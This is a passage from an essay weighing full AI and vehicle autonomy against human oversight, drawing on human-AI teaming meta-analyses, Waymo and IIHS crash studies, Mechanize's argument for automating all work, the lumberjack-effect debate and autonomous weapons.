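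Both analyses also suggest an alternative to removing the person. Someone who makes the result worse by checking the AI's work may improve it by doing a separate part of the task. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision, so the person was largely redoing work the AI had already done. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. On average, those combinations did better than either people or AI alone, though three experiments are too few to be sure. The 2026 analysis likewise found better results where people and AI divided the work.

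The experimenters also knew which performer was better because they had tested both. A company that wants to give the work to the better one has to run a similar test, and repeat it when the task changes. Average scores may also mislead, because a reviewer who wrongly overrules the AI ten times and prevents one disaster looks like a poor reviewer, even if preventing the disaster mattered more than the ten errors. The experiments therefore support full autonomy only for particular tasks where the AI has proved better and no single mistake is very harmful.

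Keeping a person in the loop can also do harm by reassuring everyone else. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that human oversight doesn't reliably prevent the harms of government algorithms, so policies that require it give agencies a "false sense of security". Suppose a welfare office uses software to detect fraud and has a clerk confirm each decision. If the clerk confirms nearly everything, the decisions are no fairer, but the office can now say that a person made them.

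This weakens one reason for keeping the clerk, but Green does not recommend letting the software run alone. Green objects that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid responsibility for the damage. The welfare office could also stop using the software, an option that is easy to forget when debating how much autonomy it should have.

### Taking the driver out

Drivers of partly automated cars have to supervise the system, a dull job that people do badly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, points out that monotony wears down drivers' attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A car without a driver avoids both problems, though it has to handle every driving situation without human help.

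Waymo's taxis provide the best evidence on whether that trade is worth making. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by the company's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles driven without a person behind the wheel. Its human baseline uses police crash reports and state mileage data, matched to the types of vehicle and road and the places where Waymo operates. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag or led to a suspected serious injury. They had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than the human baseline, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

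Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. The human figure includes an allowance for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that allowance, the reduction would still be about three-quarters.

An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar result. The institute's researchers reviewed the crash reports that companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The overall crash rate ranged from 76% lower than that of human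 drivers in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

These results have several limits:

- The baseline is the average driver, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful, sober driver.
- Waymo has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison of deaths.
- The company's figures leave out freeways and come from cities with little snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' observation that the cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.
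- The cars are often empty, so there may be nobody inside to hurt.

The last of these matters more for some measures than for others. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of driverless cars from several companies with police-reported crashes of ordinary cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when someone was in the car. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the difference. These figures measure how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo also notes that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle involved were down 82%. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

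A Waymo car can still request information from a remote worker when it encounters something confusing. The figures therefore show that a car can be safer without somebody in the driver's seat, but they don't show that it would be as safe with no human help at all. They also don't compare driverless taxis with attentive drivers who have the best driver assistance, which is the comparison an advocate of human-machine cooperation would want.

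Driverless trains were running long before driverless taxis. Trains on London's Docklands Light Railway have their own track, with no cyclists or double-parked lorries, so fairly simple and predictable automation is enough. The railway's builders made full autonomy much easier by controlling the surroundings.

The taxis and trains are strong evidence for full autonomy within fixed operating conditions, but much weaker evidence for Level 5, because they succeed partly because people chose where they would run. A taxi company can add one city at a time and check the crash rate in each without aiming for Level 5, and Waymo has expanded in roughly this way since its former head dismissed that level. The best argument for Level 5 is still that it would let people who can't drive go wherever drivers can. But no Level 5 car exists, so nobody knows how safe one would be.

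### Mechanize's case for automating all work

One of the founders of Mechanize, an AI start-up, announced the company in April 2025 with the stated aim of the "full automation of all work", as Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. That October, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) set out the company's reasoning in *The future of AI is already written*, claiming that full automation is both inevitable and desirable.

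The argument for inevitability starts with the history of invention. Two people independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for two inventors of the telephone filed patent papers on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish developed irrigation, currency and standing armies without contact with each other. Barnett and colleagues conclude that inventions tend to appear once the earlier inventions they depend on exist, whatever anyone chooses.

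They accept that societies sometimes reject a technology, but think this happens only when there is a good substitute or the benefits are slow to arrive. The United States could restrict nuclear power because it had coal and gas, but many countries built nuclear weapons because they had no comparable substitute. Human cloning would take decades to give any country an advantage. AI that replaces workers, they argue, would bring large advantages quickly, so countries and companies that refused it would fall behind. For example, a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once, while a person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one.

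In *Technocalvinism*, Drago disputes the history. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, and Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, thinks they could do the same for AI that assists workers. He also finds it odd that Mechanize is recruiting people to bring about something it considers inevitable.

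That last point isn't quite fair, since Barnett and colleagues say that people can still choose whether to hasten the change. The wheel is a better objection, because it shows that a society can have an invention without putting it to an obvious use. A more recent example is London's Victoria Line, whose trains have driven themselves between stations since 1968 but still have an operator in the cab. The two telephone filings suggest that somebody would have invented the telephone anyway, but they don't show that people had to use it in any particular way. The argument from competition is stronger than the one from history, but it applies only where removing the last person brings a large advantage. In some jobs, customers may prefer a person or the law may require one.

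The argument that full autonomy would be beneficial is much shorter. Barnett and colleagues expect material abundance, cures that greatly extend billions of lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They say these gains will probably far exceed the costs, but they don't estimate the costs or explain who would receive the income that people now earn by working.

This claim doesn't follow from inevitability, since many inevitable things are unwelcome. If full automation is coming anyway, the only benefit of hurrying is that the cures arrive sooner, and hurrying leaves people less time to prepare. Earlier cures may matter a great deal to someone with a fatal disease. But the cures depend on automating medical research and the industries that support it, not teaching or restaurant work. They are a reason for extensive autonomy in some fields, whereas Mechanize wants it in all of them.

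Mechanize's essay has no numbered levels, but it presents full automation as the natural endpoint more openly than any of the ladders do. It compares humanity to a stream that runs down to the valley floor whatever people put in its way.

### What happens when the automation fails

Critics of high automation often cite the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves performance while everything works but worsens it when the automation fails, because the operator has lost track of what is happening. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments supported this. It ranked the versions of the system in each experiment from least to most automated and compared that ranking with people's performance. The average rank correlation was 0.51 with routine performance and −0.34 with performance after people had to take over. The harm was most likely where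 automation went from helping people analyse information to choosing actions for them.

Jamieson and Skraaning objected that only four of the 18 experiments had participants who weren't students. Of those four, one found that more automation improved routine performance, two found no effect and one found that it made performance worse. They then ran a more realistic test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not harm their performance when a fault occurred, and on the researchers' measure it improved their awareness of the situation.

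Several researchers who wrote the meta-analysis were unconvinced. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues point out that the fault was in one of the plant's valves and the computer support kept working, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the support itself. The study's researchers also had not measured routine performance, and their test of awareness asked operators which readings mattered, not what the readings were. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

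The objection about the valve is strong, since working software would be expected to help people deal with a broken valve. But the experiments were on students, so they still aren't evidence about professionals. Wickens and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the effect occurs in complex real workplaces.

Settling the dispute over the lumberjack effect would not decide whether to remove people, because all of these experiments concern partial automation, in which somebody is still there to deal with failures. A supporter of full autonomy could accept the effect and conclude that people make poor emergency backups, so the machine should handle its own failures, while a critic could conclude from the same evidence that systems should be less automated so that operators stay alert. If the simulator result is right, highly automated systems with human operators may work well,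 but that doesn't show they work better than systems without operators.

The choice depends partly on whether the machine can stop safely when it can't continue. A taxi can usually pull over and a train can stop on its track, but an aircraft in mid-flight can't do either. This is another reason success in one set of operating conditions is a poor guide to success in others.

### What a performance score leaves out

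Removing the human driver may make it clearer who is responsible for a crash. When a partly automated car crashes, the driver and the manufacturer can blame each other, but if the car had no driver, the company can't blame one. Outsiders can hold the company to account only if they know how its cars perform, however. IIHS notes that US rules require companies to report crashes but not the distance their cars have driven. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate how often those other companies' cars crash.

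People also lose skills they stop using. Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 results don't show how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills, so it might improve performance now but worsen it later. Few passengers need to know how to drive a Docklands train, but the loss of surgical skill would be serious if a machine failed halfway through an operation. Somebody also has to know enough medicine to notice when an AI's treatment plans are getting worse.

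The power to refuse is harder to measure. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* cites a proposal that people should keep "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons, including the power to suspend an attack. More than 4,900 AI and robotics researchers have signed an open letter calling to ban weapons beyond such control. An army that judged its weapons by how many targets they hit would count a suspended attack as a failure, even if the target turned out to be a school.

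The same paper mentions the opposing view that fully autonomous weapons would be morally acceptable if they reliably obeyed the laws of war. Such a weapon might refuse an unlawful attack more consistently than a frightened soldier would. The paper asks whose laws the weapon would follow and how anyone could confirm that it did. Another difficulty is that the weapon's refusals would depend on whoever programmed it, while soldiers can refuse for reasons their commanders never approved.

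How much automation weakens society's power to refuse depends on how far it goes. A driverless train barely reduces that power, but if machines did all the work, a government or employer with a terrible plan would no longer need anyone's cooperation to carry it out. Barnett and colleagues do not discuss this loss.
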